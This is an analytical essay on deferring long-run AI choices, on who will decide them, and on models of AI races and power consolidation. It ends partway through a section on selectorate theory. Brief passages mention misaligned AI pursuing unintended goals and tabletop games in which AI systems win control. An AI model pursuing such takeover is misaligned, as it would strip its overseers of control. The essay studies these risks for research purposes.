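# Who will hold power when deferred AI choices come due

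## Deferred choices and who will make them

Advanced artificial intelligence raises choices that could shape the future for a very long time, and many people who think about them propose leaving the largest ones for later. Deferral means leaving a choice open now so that whoever holds power later can make it. The choice comes due when nobody can put it off any longer, or when someone has both the power and the wish to settle it. That someone is the later decider, and may be a person, a company, a government or some larger body. The usual reason for deferral is that later people will know more, but much of the case for it also depends on whether the people who know more will be the people in charge.

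The use of space is one deferred choice. Other planets and stars hold vastly more matter and energy than Earth, and nobody has decided who may own these resources or whether people should spread there at all. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) consider leaving the decision on settlement to descendants, who would have better science, better forecasts and more time for moral philosophy. Who owns the resources also matters. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) imagines a future in which every person gets an astronomical share of resources to use as they wish, and notes that a few of those people would be sadists.

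People also haven't settled what they owe AI systems. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. In a passage that appears in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the company declines to overstate or dismiss the chance that Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic treats the document as its current thinking, which will change over time.

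A third choice concerns how far AI may exceed human ability. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, under the proposal, AI companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards before each step up. Altman added in a post, quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. The people who decide when to raise the limits may therefore not be the people who set them now.

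The most ambitious plan of this kind is the long reflection, a possibly very long period in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then works out what it values before doing anything it cannot undo. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. MacAskill now argues for a looser goal called viatopia, a state of society from which people can steer towards a good future without having chosen one in advance. He discusses it in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026). The worry behind viatopia is that an early lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, could make permanent an error that nobody can yet see. MacAskill's model is the US Constitutional Convention, which set a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. Open questions include who should hold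 power in viatopia and how widely it should be shared.

### Option value and the same decider

Economists have studied the gain from waiting since the 1970s. They call it option value: the expected gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. Traeger (2013), in *What’s the Option?*, sets it out in a model with two periods. A decision maker can preserve an ecosystem or alter it, and alteration is irreversible. Some uncertain quantity, θ, such as the true worth of the ecosystem, comes to light between the periods. A decision maker who preserves now gets to choose again. If u₁ and u₂ stand for welfare in the two periods, preserving now is worth

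u₁ + E[ max u₂ ] to someone who will learn θ before choosing again, and

u₁ + max E[ u₂ ] to someone who will have to choose again without learning it.

Here E is the average over the possible values of θ, and max picks the best second-period choice. The difference between the two lines is the quasi-option value, the part of option value that comes from learning. It cannot be negative, because a person who sees θ first can always do whatever they would have done without seeing it.

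That guarantee assumes that the same decision maker acts in both periods, so the same u₂ is used both to make the later choice and to judge it. If a different person who maximises some other payoff decides in the second period, the guarantee no longer holds. The newcomer learns θ and picks what is best for the newcomer, but the first decision maker still judges the result by u₂, so waiting can be worth less than choosing without knowing θ. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge in a footnote that, in general, giving future agents more options can be bad if their values or judgement are worse.

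OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for a choice between keeping a forest and clearing it for farming. Waiting one period and then preserving the forest is worth 320 in total if it turns out to be very valuable, and 60 if it does not. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. A decider who waits will therefore preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 230, against 190 for a commitment to preserve the forest forever. But if a timber company takes over before the second period and will clear the land even if the forest proves very valuable, waiting is worth 140, which is 50 less than the permanent commitment.

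People seem to value their own options highly. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa, which compared having the improvement now with putting off the decision for a year to learn more. The implied price of giving up that year of learning was more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average. The sample is small, but the result fits the theory, and respondents were considering a later choice of their own. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum about using evidence to do good, wrote that the argument for keeping an option open works best when the person who keeps it open will also use it. Even that person might lose their ideals or grow selfish in the meantime, and humanity as a whole is much less reliable than one's later self.

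Delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved, as the OECD chapter points out. Anthropic's constitution, in another line that ITPro quotes, says some questions about AI sentience may never be fully resolved. To the extent that this is true, waiting for an answer is a poor reason to defer. Delay can also let harm grow, as in the OECD's example of climate policy, where warming and its damage increase while governments wait for better science. Something similar would be true of AI systems if they can suffer, because companies keep building and running them while the question of what they are owed stays open.

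### When deferral pays

The value of deferring a choice depends on who will make it later. Suppose that settling the choice now yields a value of 60. A wise later decider, meaning one who combines knowledge, careful reasoning, concern for others' interests and readiness to change their mind, would get 90. A self-serving decider who is just as well informed would produce only 20 for everyone concerned. If p is the chance that the wise decider holds power when the choice comes due, deferral is worth 90p + 20(1 − p), which exceeds 60 only if p is greater than 4/7, or about 57%.

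The numbers are invented, but the formula is general. The threshold equals (value of deciding now − value of the bad outcome) / (value of the wise outcome − value of the bad outcome). If self-serving deciders do only a little harm, for an outcome worth 50, a 25% chance of wise deciders is enough. If the outcome would be worth −100, the chance has to exceed 84%. Both kinds of decider in this example have knowledge, so it does not explain the difference between them.

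People who argue for deferral often imagine an informed, patient and fair-minded person deliberating. Assuming that such a person will make the choice means setting p at 1.

### The objection from bad futures

Much of this debate began with discussions of human extinction. One argument is that anyone unsure whether the future will be good should keep humanity going and let descendants judge. Extinction closes every option, while survivors can still decide whether to settle space, or even whether to carry on at all. *The expected value of the long-term future* contains a short version of this argument, with the caveat that "not everyone enjoys option value". An animal or a digital mind in pain has no say in the later choice, so keeping that choice open helps such a being only if whoever finally chooses cares about it.

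Critics answer that bad futures and bad decision-makers are correlated. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a full version of this objection, based on four premises.

1. Leaving the choice to later people adds value only if they would choose better than people today and then act on their choice.
2. People good enough to hold back from settling space on moral grounds would probably have settled it fairly well anyway.
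3. Most of the expected harm lies in futures that indifferent or malicious agents control.
4. Those agents would choose worse than people could now.

If all four hold, the option is available mainly in the futures that need it least.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but it requires a lot of later deciders. To refrain from settling space, they would need good enough values, a good enough grasp of what settlement would be like, and enough unselfishness to resist strong economic incentives. They would also need to coordinate, because if there are many independent powers, any one of them could start settlement alone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect later people to do better on knowledge, rationality and coordination. They are less sure about values and unselfishness, which they expect to improve only in a considerable fraction of possible futures. A little progress on each would not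 be enough, because the option has value only past a threshold.

Premise 2 seems plausible, though good people make mistakes. The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least support. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call it plausible but offer no data, and their example of a bad agent is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In that case, no human would make the later decisions. Someone who accepts premise 3 because of misaligned AI would need further evidence to extend it to presidents or chief executives. Premise 4 holds for agents whose aims are alien or cruel, but is less certain for those who are merely selfish.

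Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the objection with made-up values for settling space, giving even odds to two moral views and even odds to two kinds of decision-maker.

| If it turns out on reflection that | Indifferent deciders | Good deciders |
|---|---|---|
| preventing harm matters most | −100 | −10, or 0 if they hold back |
| creating good things matters too | −5 | 100 |

Only the good deciders use the option, and only in one cell, so the −100 does not change and the average over the four cells rises by just 2.5, from −3.75 to −1.25. That is less than a tenth of the 28.75 that would be gained if every decider could be relied on to hold back whenever settlement was bad. In a separate model, where the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future is −0.9 to 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option value at 0.07. They call it fairly moderate and very dependent on one's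 moral and empirical views.

Gloor, writing for people whose main moral concern is preventing suffering, attributes the risk more to accident than to malice. On this account, most expected future suffering comes from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people have control, so nobody ever makes the deferred choice. If philosophically sophisticated altruists who are willing to change course do end up in charge, most of the bad futures have already been avoided.

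The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects these passages and asks why a terrible world would be so terrible if its inhabitants had the motivation and coordination to end it. In a passage included there, Anthony DiGiovanni writes that if settlers leave before any shared moral reflection has got far, the distances between the resulting civilisations could make later coordination very hard. The choice about space might therefore come due with the first departures, long before the reflection is over. One commenter doubts even the futures that look safe, because humans who reflect at length might still endorse harsh retribution or the punishment of outsiders, or accept enormous risks of suffering for enormous gains.

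### What survives the objection

Gloor thinks option value keeps some force despite the objection, for three reasons. First, some risk of terrible outcomes will remain after a long reflection, and people can then reduce it. Second, descendants will know more about the world. Discoveries in infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes in an infinite universe) or anthropics (how to reason from the fact of one's own existence) could change which harms look largest, and might show, for instance, that failures to act matter more than they seem to now. Third, if many people come to believe, after reflection, that creating happy lives is very important, their future probably contains more of what that belief values than anyone would have guessed while still unsure. Gloor concludes that option value raises the importance of avoiding extinction quite a bit, though not overwhelmingly.

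A different reply starts from premise 4. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a later decider need not share all of today's values. Suppose people today care only about X, while their successors care equally about X, Y and Z. The successors might still bring about more X because they know much more. If they put a third of their effort into X and are four times as effective, they will produce a third more X than people today would. This is probably the best case for leaving choices to deciders who are competent and only moderately selfish. The argument fails when the decider gives no weight to the interests at stake, as could easily happen with AI systems.

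The value of deferring a choice also depends on what one is unsure about. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, option value is larger when the doubt is moral and one expects later people to be decent and better informed. If the doubt is whether later people will care about others, deferring to them gains nothing. Choices about AI involve both kinds of doubt. For example, someone can be unsure what a digital mind is owed and, separately, fear who will be answering that question in thirty years.

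Finally, the objection is narrower than its name suggests. Another commenter complained that the forum post's title would lead readers to think that increasing option value never works, when the post's target is the argument for preventing extinction. The complaint seems fair, because efforts to put better people in a position to decide, or to keep bad choices reversible, also preserve options. The four premises don't count against these efforts, and if anything the objection is a reason to make them.

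### Three ways a later decider can differ

The imagined deliberator and the actual later decider could come apart for several reasons, and it helps to keep them separate.

A selection effect occurs when the contest for power favours some traits, so the people who later make the decisions differ from other people. In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill gives the example of authoritarian leaders. Stalin, Hitler and Mao were not randomly selected people who happened to have total power, and Wiblin suggests that anyone who reaches supreme power has passed through some bad filters. These three cases show that a contest for power can put the worst people in charge, but they don't establish how often that happens.

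An office effect is a change in a person's values or judgement that comes from holding power. Wiblin describes people who gain influence within an organisation, or become wealthy or respected, and stop getting the pushback that used to improve their ideas. Someone who changes in this way may have been sensible when they won their post.

An incentive effect is a difference in conduct that comes from the position and would arise whoever held it. For example, the head of an AI company might prefer to wait before raising a limit on capabilities but expect a rival to raise it first. A kinder or more thoughtful person in the same job would face the same pressure.

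If a lottery chose the decider, selection effects would disappear. Office effects would still build up over the years as the winner got used to the job. Incentive effects would be there from the first day and would fade only if the situation changed, for example because the rival accepted the same limit. An agreement among companies of the kind OpenAI proposes would change incentives, but not who leads the companies or how leading them affects a person.

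Even the lottery would not produce the imagined deliberator. MacAskill thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral conception, even after reflection, so he favours spreading power widely. This worry would apply to a decent person picked at random as well as to the winner of a contest. MacAskill also acknowledges the opposing view, common among people worried about existential risk, that a few powerful actors might get the world through the dangerous period more safely than many actors who could each cause a catastrophe.

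### The baseline problem

None of this shows that deciding now is better. Today's deciders also won contests, through elections, party careers, promotions and the competition for investors and customers, and they hold office and respond to incentives like anyone else. The character of AI systems may influence how people reason about everything else, and MacAskill told Wiblin that a handful of AI companies are currently deciding it. Wiblin replied that it might be a handful of people inside those companies.

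The right comparison is therefore between the winners of present contests for power and the winners of later ones. In the worked example, the figure of 60 assumed that people today would decide reasonably well. If they would instead decide largely in their own favour, and the result were worth only 30, deferral would be better whenever the chance of a wise later decider was above one in seven. Deferral is worse in this respect only if the later winners are worse people than the present ones, or harder to correct.

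The chance of correcting a bad later choice lowers the threshold a good deal. If deciding now is again worth 60, and voters, courts or rivals have an even chance of overturning a self-serving later choice and bringing the result back up to 60, the bad branch is worth 40 on average instead of 20. The threshold then falls from 57% to 40%. AI might remove that chance by making one group's power permanent, which would return the threshold to 57% even if the later decider were no worse a person than before.

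A decision made now binds only those who lack the power to ignore it later. A treaty on asteroid ownership signed this year would last only as long as the states and companies able to reach the asteroids chose to respect it. Deciding such a question now therefore differs less from deferring it than it seems, because those states and companies would determine the outcome either way.

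## Models and games of the race to advanced AI

Whoever makes the deferred choices will probably have outpaced some rivals first. Economists and AI researchers have built many models of such races, mostly to study the chance of a disaster along the way, but the models also bear on who wins. A race can give every team an incentive to be careless, whoever runs it, though this effect may fade once the race is over. A race can also have a selection effect, making teams that were already careless more likely to win. Those winners will probably stay careless afterward.

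### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out one of the earliest models of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ with equal likelihood.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
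4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A successful winner gets 1, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

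In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the expected gain is se × ε/µ. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

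s = µ / (en),

or the teams choose total safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If all capabilities are public, what counts is the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting corners to overtake. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

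| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, and adding teams usually raises it. Information can raise it too. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' skill sets its precautions for an average situation, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, cuts them much further. Greater returns to skill (a higher µ) lower the risk in every case. If µ is 4, the risk for two teams with full enmity falls to 0% when neither knows any team's skill, 8% when each knows only its own, and 23% when each knows both.

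Some of this depends on the rule that the higher score always wins. If a small lead instead only improves a state's odds of winning, public knowledge of capabilities tends to be safer than private knowledge, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

In all three versions of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the most capable team wins. Every team has the same enmity and follows the same rule, so the race cannot select for a careless type of team. When teams know only their own capabilities, safety rises with capability, so the winner is also the most careful team or tied for it. The danger in the model therefore comes entirely from competitive pressure.

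### Followers who gamble

Teams with identical preferences may still behave differently if one is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to use a new technology first. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up in every period. It can wait or deploy any version its knowledge allows. The most powerful version is the most likely to win and to cause a disaster, which reduces both states' payoffs by 1. Losing the race reduces a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1. A state at level 3 can deploy without risk, which gives both states a reason to wait.

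When enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much hope of winning, the follower holds back unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the follower's technology is fairly good, the follower gambles, and the leader sometimes deploys early to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster. In that situation the danger falls if the follower catches up, because each state can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

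Safety research can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In an example with e = 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version if a single use has more than about a 20% chance of causing disaster. If research lowers that chance below about 17%, both states use their most powerful versions at every stage. Stafford and colleagues report only the safest equilibrium in each case, so real rivals could face a higher risk.

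A careless state can win this race from behind. It is careless because it is behind, and its rival would gamble if the two swapped places, so its win is not evidence that the race selects for states that are careless by nature.

### What caution needs to survive

A danger that everyone recognises may still not slow the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two identical players who decide when to move first. As *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains, misaligned AI would cost the leader and the follower the same amount, so this loss cancels out when a player compares leading with following, though it still affects whether the project is worth doing at all. If the loss is large enough, there are conditions in which both players race even though the expected value is negative. Tan calls this range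 of conditions the Suicide Region.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, each of two firms advances until it stops for good. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so firms that stop can keep their profits safely. A firm wants to continue as long as a little more progress raises its profits, in percentage terms, faster than it raises the chance of losing everything. Beyond that point, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both expressed roughly this preference in January 2026. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past that point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will follow.

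Caution is more fragile when news travels slowly. A firm that stops then loses ground while its rival, who hasn't noticed, keeps adding to the danger. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In a version with constant danger, the minimum speed of detection is

rα / (λ − α + β),

where r is the rate at which firms discount the future, α is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress, and λ is the rate of disaster. A higher λ makes cooperation easier, because racing becomes less attractive.

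Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival is a "crazy" type who never stops. If firms think this very likely, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they think it somewhat less likely, there are equilibria in which they stop together immediately and others in which they race to disaster. If they think it less likely still, two sane firms almost always stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm then loses little by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. In one numerical example, speeding up detection first eliminates the equilibrium in which the firms stop together, and detection must then become about four times faster again before a firm does better by stopping first.

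Nothing could persuade the crazy rival to stop, so if the other firm stops, the crazy one ends up in front. This is a kind of selection, but the crazy firm's lead ends in disaster, so it wouldn't be there to make any later choices.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, both inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. Because the racing figures are inputs, the informative result is the size of the gap between the two outcomes.

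That gap in risk has two causes. Each lab wants the commercial prize for leading, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When Gan removes the prize from the model first, over 90% of the gap disappears. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Gan also finds that the accord six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026 would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but lets each lab choose its speed. Publishing every finding about capabilities immediately would slow the race, at least in its ideal form, because no lab could get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous,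 because teams in their model learn how strong a rival is and not, as in Gan's, how to match it.

The pressure could also be weaker than these models suggest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the usual view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best move whatever the other side does. They argue that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, that racing raises several risks for the racer too, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, some developers race because they have misjudged their own interests. Not everyone makes the same misjudgement, and selection acts on such differences.

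### How strongly a race selects

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race selects for less cautious teams, because building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) is faster and easier for a team that ignores safety. When many teams can act alone, the least cautious may therefore decide the outcome for everyone. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

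Careless developers have less of an advantage when differences in skill or luck are large compared with how much caution slows a developer down. Suppose that two developers each have a skill drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and that caution lowers one developer's score by 0.2. The cautious developer wins only if its skill is more than 0.2 higher, which happens 32% of the time (0.8² / 2). The careless one wins the other 68%. If skill ranges from 0 to 5 and caution still reduces the score by 0.2, the careless developer wins just 54% of the time.

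Selection for careless developers is stronger in a crowded field. If skill ranges from 0 to 1 and one careless developer races nine cautious ones, the careless one wins 30% of the time, three times its equal share of 10%. This happens because the winner of a large field usually has skill near the top of the range, where a small head start matters most. If skill ranges from 0 to 5, the careless developer wins only 14% of the time, even in a field of ten.

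The example counts the delay from caution only once, but caution may slow a team down at every stage. *To regulate or not* (2019) models AI development as a series of steps, which unsafe developers complete faster. The more steps there are, the less luck matters compared with this speed advantage. Suppose each step brings average progress of 1 for a cautious team and 1.1 for a careless one, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The careless team is ahead about 59% of the time after 10 steps, 76% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. Lasting differences in skill would also build up, so a cautious team that was more than 10% better would still expect to win a long race.

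Disasters have the opposite effect. If a careless winner has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves nobody in charge, and a cautious winner has none, then the careless winner's share falls from 68% in the first example to 52% of the futures in which anyone is left to decide. This is a terrible way to get better deciders, because about a third of all futures are lost. It also removes only developers whose carelessness causes accidents, not those who are careful with machines but ruthless with people.

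Pressure and selection can also operate together. Armstrong and colleagues mention that their teams could differ in enmity, but they don't work this out. Suppose two teams with µ = 1 know neither their own capability nor each other's, and one has an enmity of 1 and the other 0.5. In equilibrium, the more hostile team chooses a safety level of about 0.68, the milder one chooses 0.78, and the hostile team wins 60% of the time. Two mild teams would both have chosen total safety, so the hostile team also makes its rival less careful.

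If the milder team had matched its rival exactly, each would have won half the time. When a race pushes all teams to behave alike, their behaviour has less effect on which one wins. This matters for deferral because a decent person who cut corners under pressure may behave well once the rivals are gone. An observer who knows only that the winner cut corners can't tell whether the winner did so only under pressure or would have done so anyway.

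Careless teams are also not necessarily unwise. A team might have high enmity because it correctly believes that its rival would rule badly, and a bold engineer might be generous and willing to listen. The models show that caution about accidents can be a disadvantage, but they don't include concern for others or readiness to change one's mind, so any claim that races select against those traits needs other evidence.

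### Races with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of people into a simple race in which each player chose Safe or Unsafe development every round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models, describes the rules. Safe moves a player forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also pays more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. Each Unsafe choice raises the player's own risk of losing everything at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

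In the experiment, falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits all drove people towards unsafe choices, which is evidence of pressure. Their attitudes to risk were only part of the explanation. The rules also select very strongly for unsafe players, because progress involves no luck. Whoever chooses Unsafe more often finishes ahead and can lose the winnings only in the final draw. Players risked only their own winnings, whereas a real AI disaster could also hurt people who had been careful.

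Intelligence Rising is a tabletop simulation game about AI development. It usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a full game takes four to five hours (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws on the experiences of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. One lesson Axios reports is that AI could develop along wildly different paths, which gives little support to any single forecast of who ends up in control.

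Forty-three games are enough to reveal recurring patterns in how players behave. But some of the facilitators describing the game helped create it, and its rules partly determine how much players gain by racing. More importantly for the question of who will make later decisions, players receive their roles at the start. Since nobody has to beat colleagues to become president or chief executive, the game can show how people act under pressure but not who would win those posts in a contest.

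RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises in which participants act as advisers to the US government. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. The two-hour sessions totalled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed the AGI threshold and asks the government for support. The exercise ends with recommendations to the president, so nobody wins or takes control.

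The participants disagreed even though they all faced the same crisis. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This suggests the choice of adviser matters even in a crisis, although six discussions among invited participants can't show which view would prevail in a real government.

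The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises sometimes end with someone in control. One player plays the AI systems and draws their goals at random, so the systems may or may not be aligned with human interests. A participant has described two of these games. In one, the United States was competent and alarmed about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause. China accepted because the alternative was probably an American victory, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was competent and alarmed, but it had little to offer the American government and the leading lab, which were less worried. There was no pause, and the AI systems won easily.

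In these two games, caution prevailed when the leading country was the cautious one. But the organisers had decided in advance which country would lead, and two games are too few to separate the effect of that decision from the players' skill. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China very little time, and one organiser thought a bolder player could have done more with it.

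## Models of how power is consolidated and kept

The winner of a race to advanced AI would need to consolidate power to make the deferred choices for everyone. Consolidation is the process by which one actor or a small group turns a lead into lasting power over the rest. A lead alone might not be enough, because rivals might catch up within months, a government might take over a winning company, and employees might refuse orders or leave. Political economists have modelled how rulers gain and keep supporters. The rulers in these models depend on other people, and much of the worry about AI is that future rulers might not depend on them.

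### From a lead to lasting power

A developer can build on a lead only if the lead lasts. If two developers each double their capability every three months and one is six months ahead, the leader stays four times as capable as its rival while both keep that pace. If growth accelerates, the same six-month lead can become a larger advantage. For example, if capability is proportional to 1/T, where T is the time left before a developer's growth hits its limits, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as its rival when the leader has 12 months left, and 7 times as capable when it has one month left.

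William MacAskill expects this kind of accelerating growth if AI comes to drive its own improvement. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, he argues that even a small lead for one country or alliance could soon become decisive. Rivals could still copy the technology, steal it, or attack while the gap is small. Speed, technical judgement and secrecy therefore help the leader stay ahead.

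The leader then needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials, engineers and investors to act on the advantage, so it helps to be persuasive, good at building coalitions, and willing to make promises that will be awkward to keep. Ruthlessness helps in disabling the remaining opponents, and wariness of able subordinates helps in staying in power. An arrangement meant to outlast its founder takes patience and planning. Some of this overlaps with wisdom, since planning requires knowledge and careful reasoning. But concern for people outside the coalition doesn't help much at any stage, and neither does a willingness to reconsider what the power is for.

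### Loyal aides and able ones

*Dictators and Their Viziers*, by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, examines how a ruler chooses a closest aide, or vizier. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, the ruler's enemies try to win over the vizier. A more competent vizier is better at judging which plots will succeed. The ruler could benefit from that skill, but the vizier can also use it to judge when betrayal is safe.

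Suppose half of all plots would succeed. An aide who joins a successful plot gains 10, one who joins a failed plot loses 20, and one who stays loyal gains nothing. An aide who can't tell strong plots from weak ones expects to lose 5 by joining (½ × 10 − ½ × 20) and so stays loyal. A more able aide, who faces the same gains and losses but judges plots correctly 90% of the time, expects to gain 7 by joining one that looks strong (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20).

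Promises of reward or punishment don't solve the ruler's problem of securing loyalty, because a reward depends on the ruler's willingness to give it later and a punishment for treason depends on the ruler surviving to inflict it. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak and vulnerable ones, give up competence to get loyalty. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of them called their model a toy model, useful for showing roughly how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

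A ruler with decent values could therefore still have poor advisers when a deferred choice comes due, because the best ones were the most dangerous to employ. This would look much like the loss of pushback that Wiblin described in successful people, but it comes from the ruler's insecure position rather than a change in character. A replacement in the same position would have reason to hire mediocre aides too.

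### When incumbents must agree to change

Bad governments also persist where nobody fears a coup. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin explain this with a model in which some current members of a government must be part of the next one. Their summary on VoxEU, an economics website, gives Cuba as an example. Nine of the 11 founding members of its highest ruling body in 1965 were still there twenty years later, despite the country's dismal economic record.

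In a simple example of the mechanism, nine politicians are ranked from 1 (the most able) to 9 (the least able), and three of them form a cabinet. A new cabinet needs the support of most of the nine and the consent of at least one member of the current cabinet. Everyone prefers a more able cabinet, but cabinet members care more about keeping their own posts.

1. The cabinet {1, 2, 3} is stable, because no abler one exists.
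2. Any cabinet that contains 1, 2 or 3 will soon become {1, 2, 3}, because that member will consent to the change.
3. The cabinet {4, 5, 6} is therefore stable too. Every abler cabinet contains 1, 2 or 3, so a member who let one of them in would soon be out of office.
4. The same reasoning protects {7, 8, 9}. Admitting anyone better leads to {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and all three members would lose their posts.

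The worst possible cabinet lasts forever, though everyone, including its members, would like the country to be better run. More surprisingly, a stronger veto can improve the cabinet. If two of the three members must consent to any change, members 8 and 9 can safely replace 7 with 1. The newcomer can't force another change alone, and neither 8 nor 9 will help, because any further improvement would lead to the helper losing office.

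The result depends on how far ahead politicians look and how much they value office compared with good government. It also assumes fixed conditions. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when new problems call for different skills, as war and peace did in Winston Churchill's career, weaker vetoes make the best government more likely to come to power. The model gives reason to worry about deferral plans in which a group of decent but limited people holds power until it hands over to wiser people. Each member might sincerely want wiser people to decide and still block the first appointment that would lead to that.

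### Whom a ruler has to please

Selectorate theory explains a leader's policies by how many supporters the leader needs to stay in office. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the selectorate, everyone with some chance of becoming an essential supporter, from the winning coalition, the members of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. All adults could vote in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, but he needed the support of only the Republican Guard and a group of kinsmen. Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and contracts, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as education and the rule of law.

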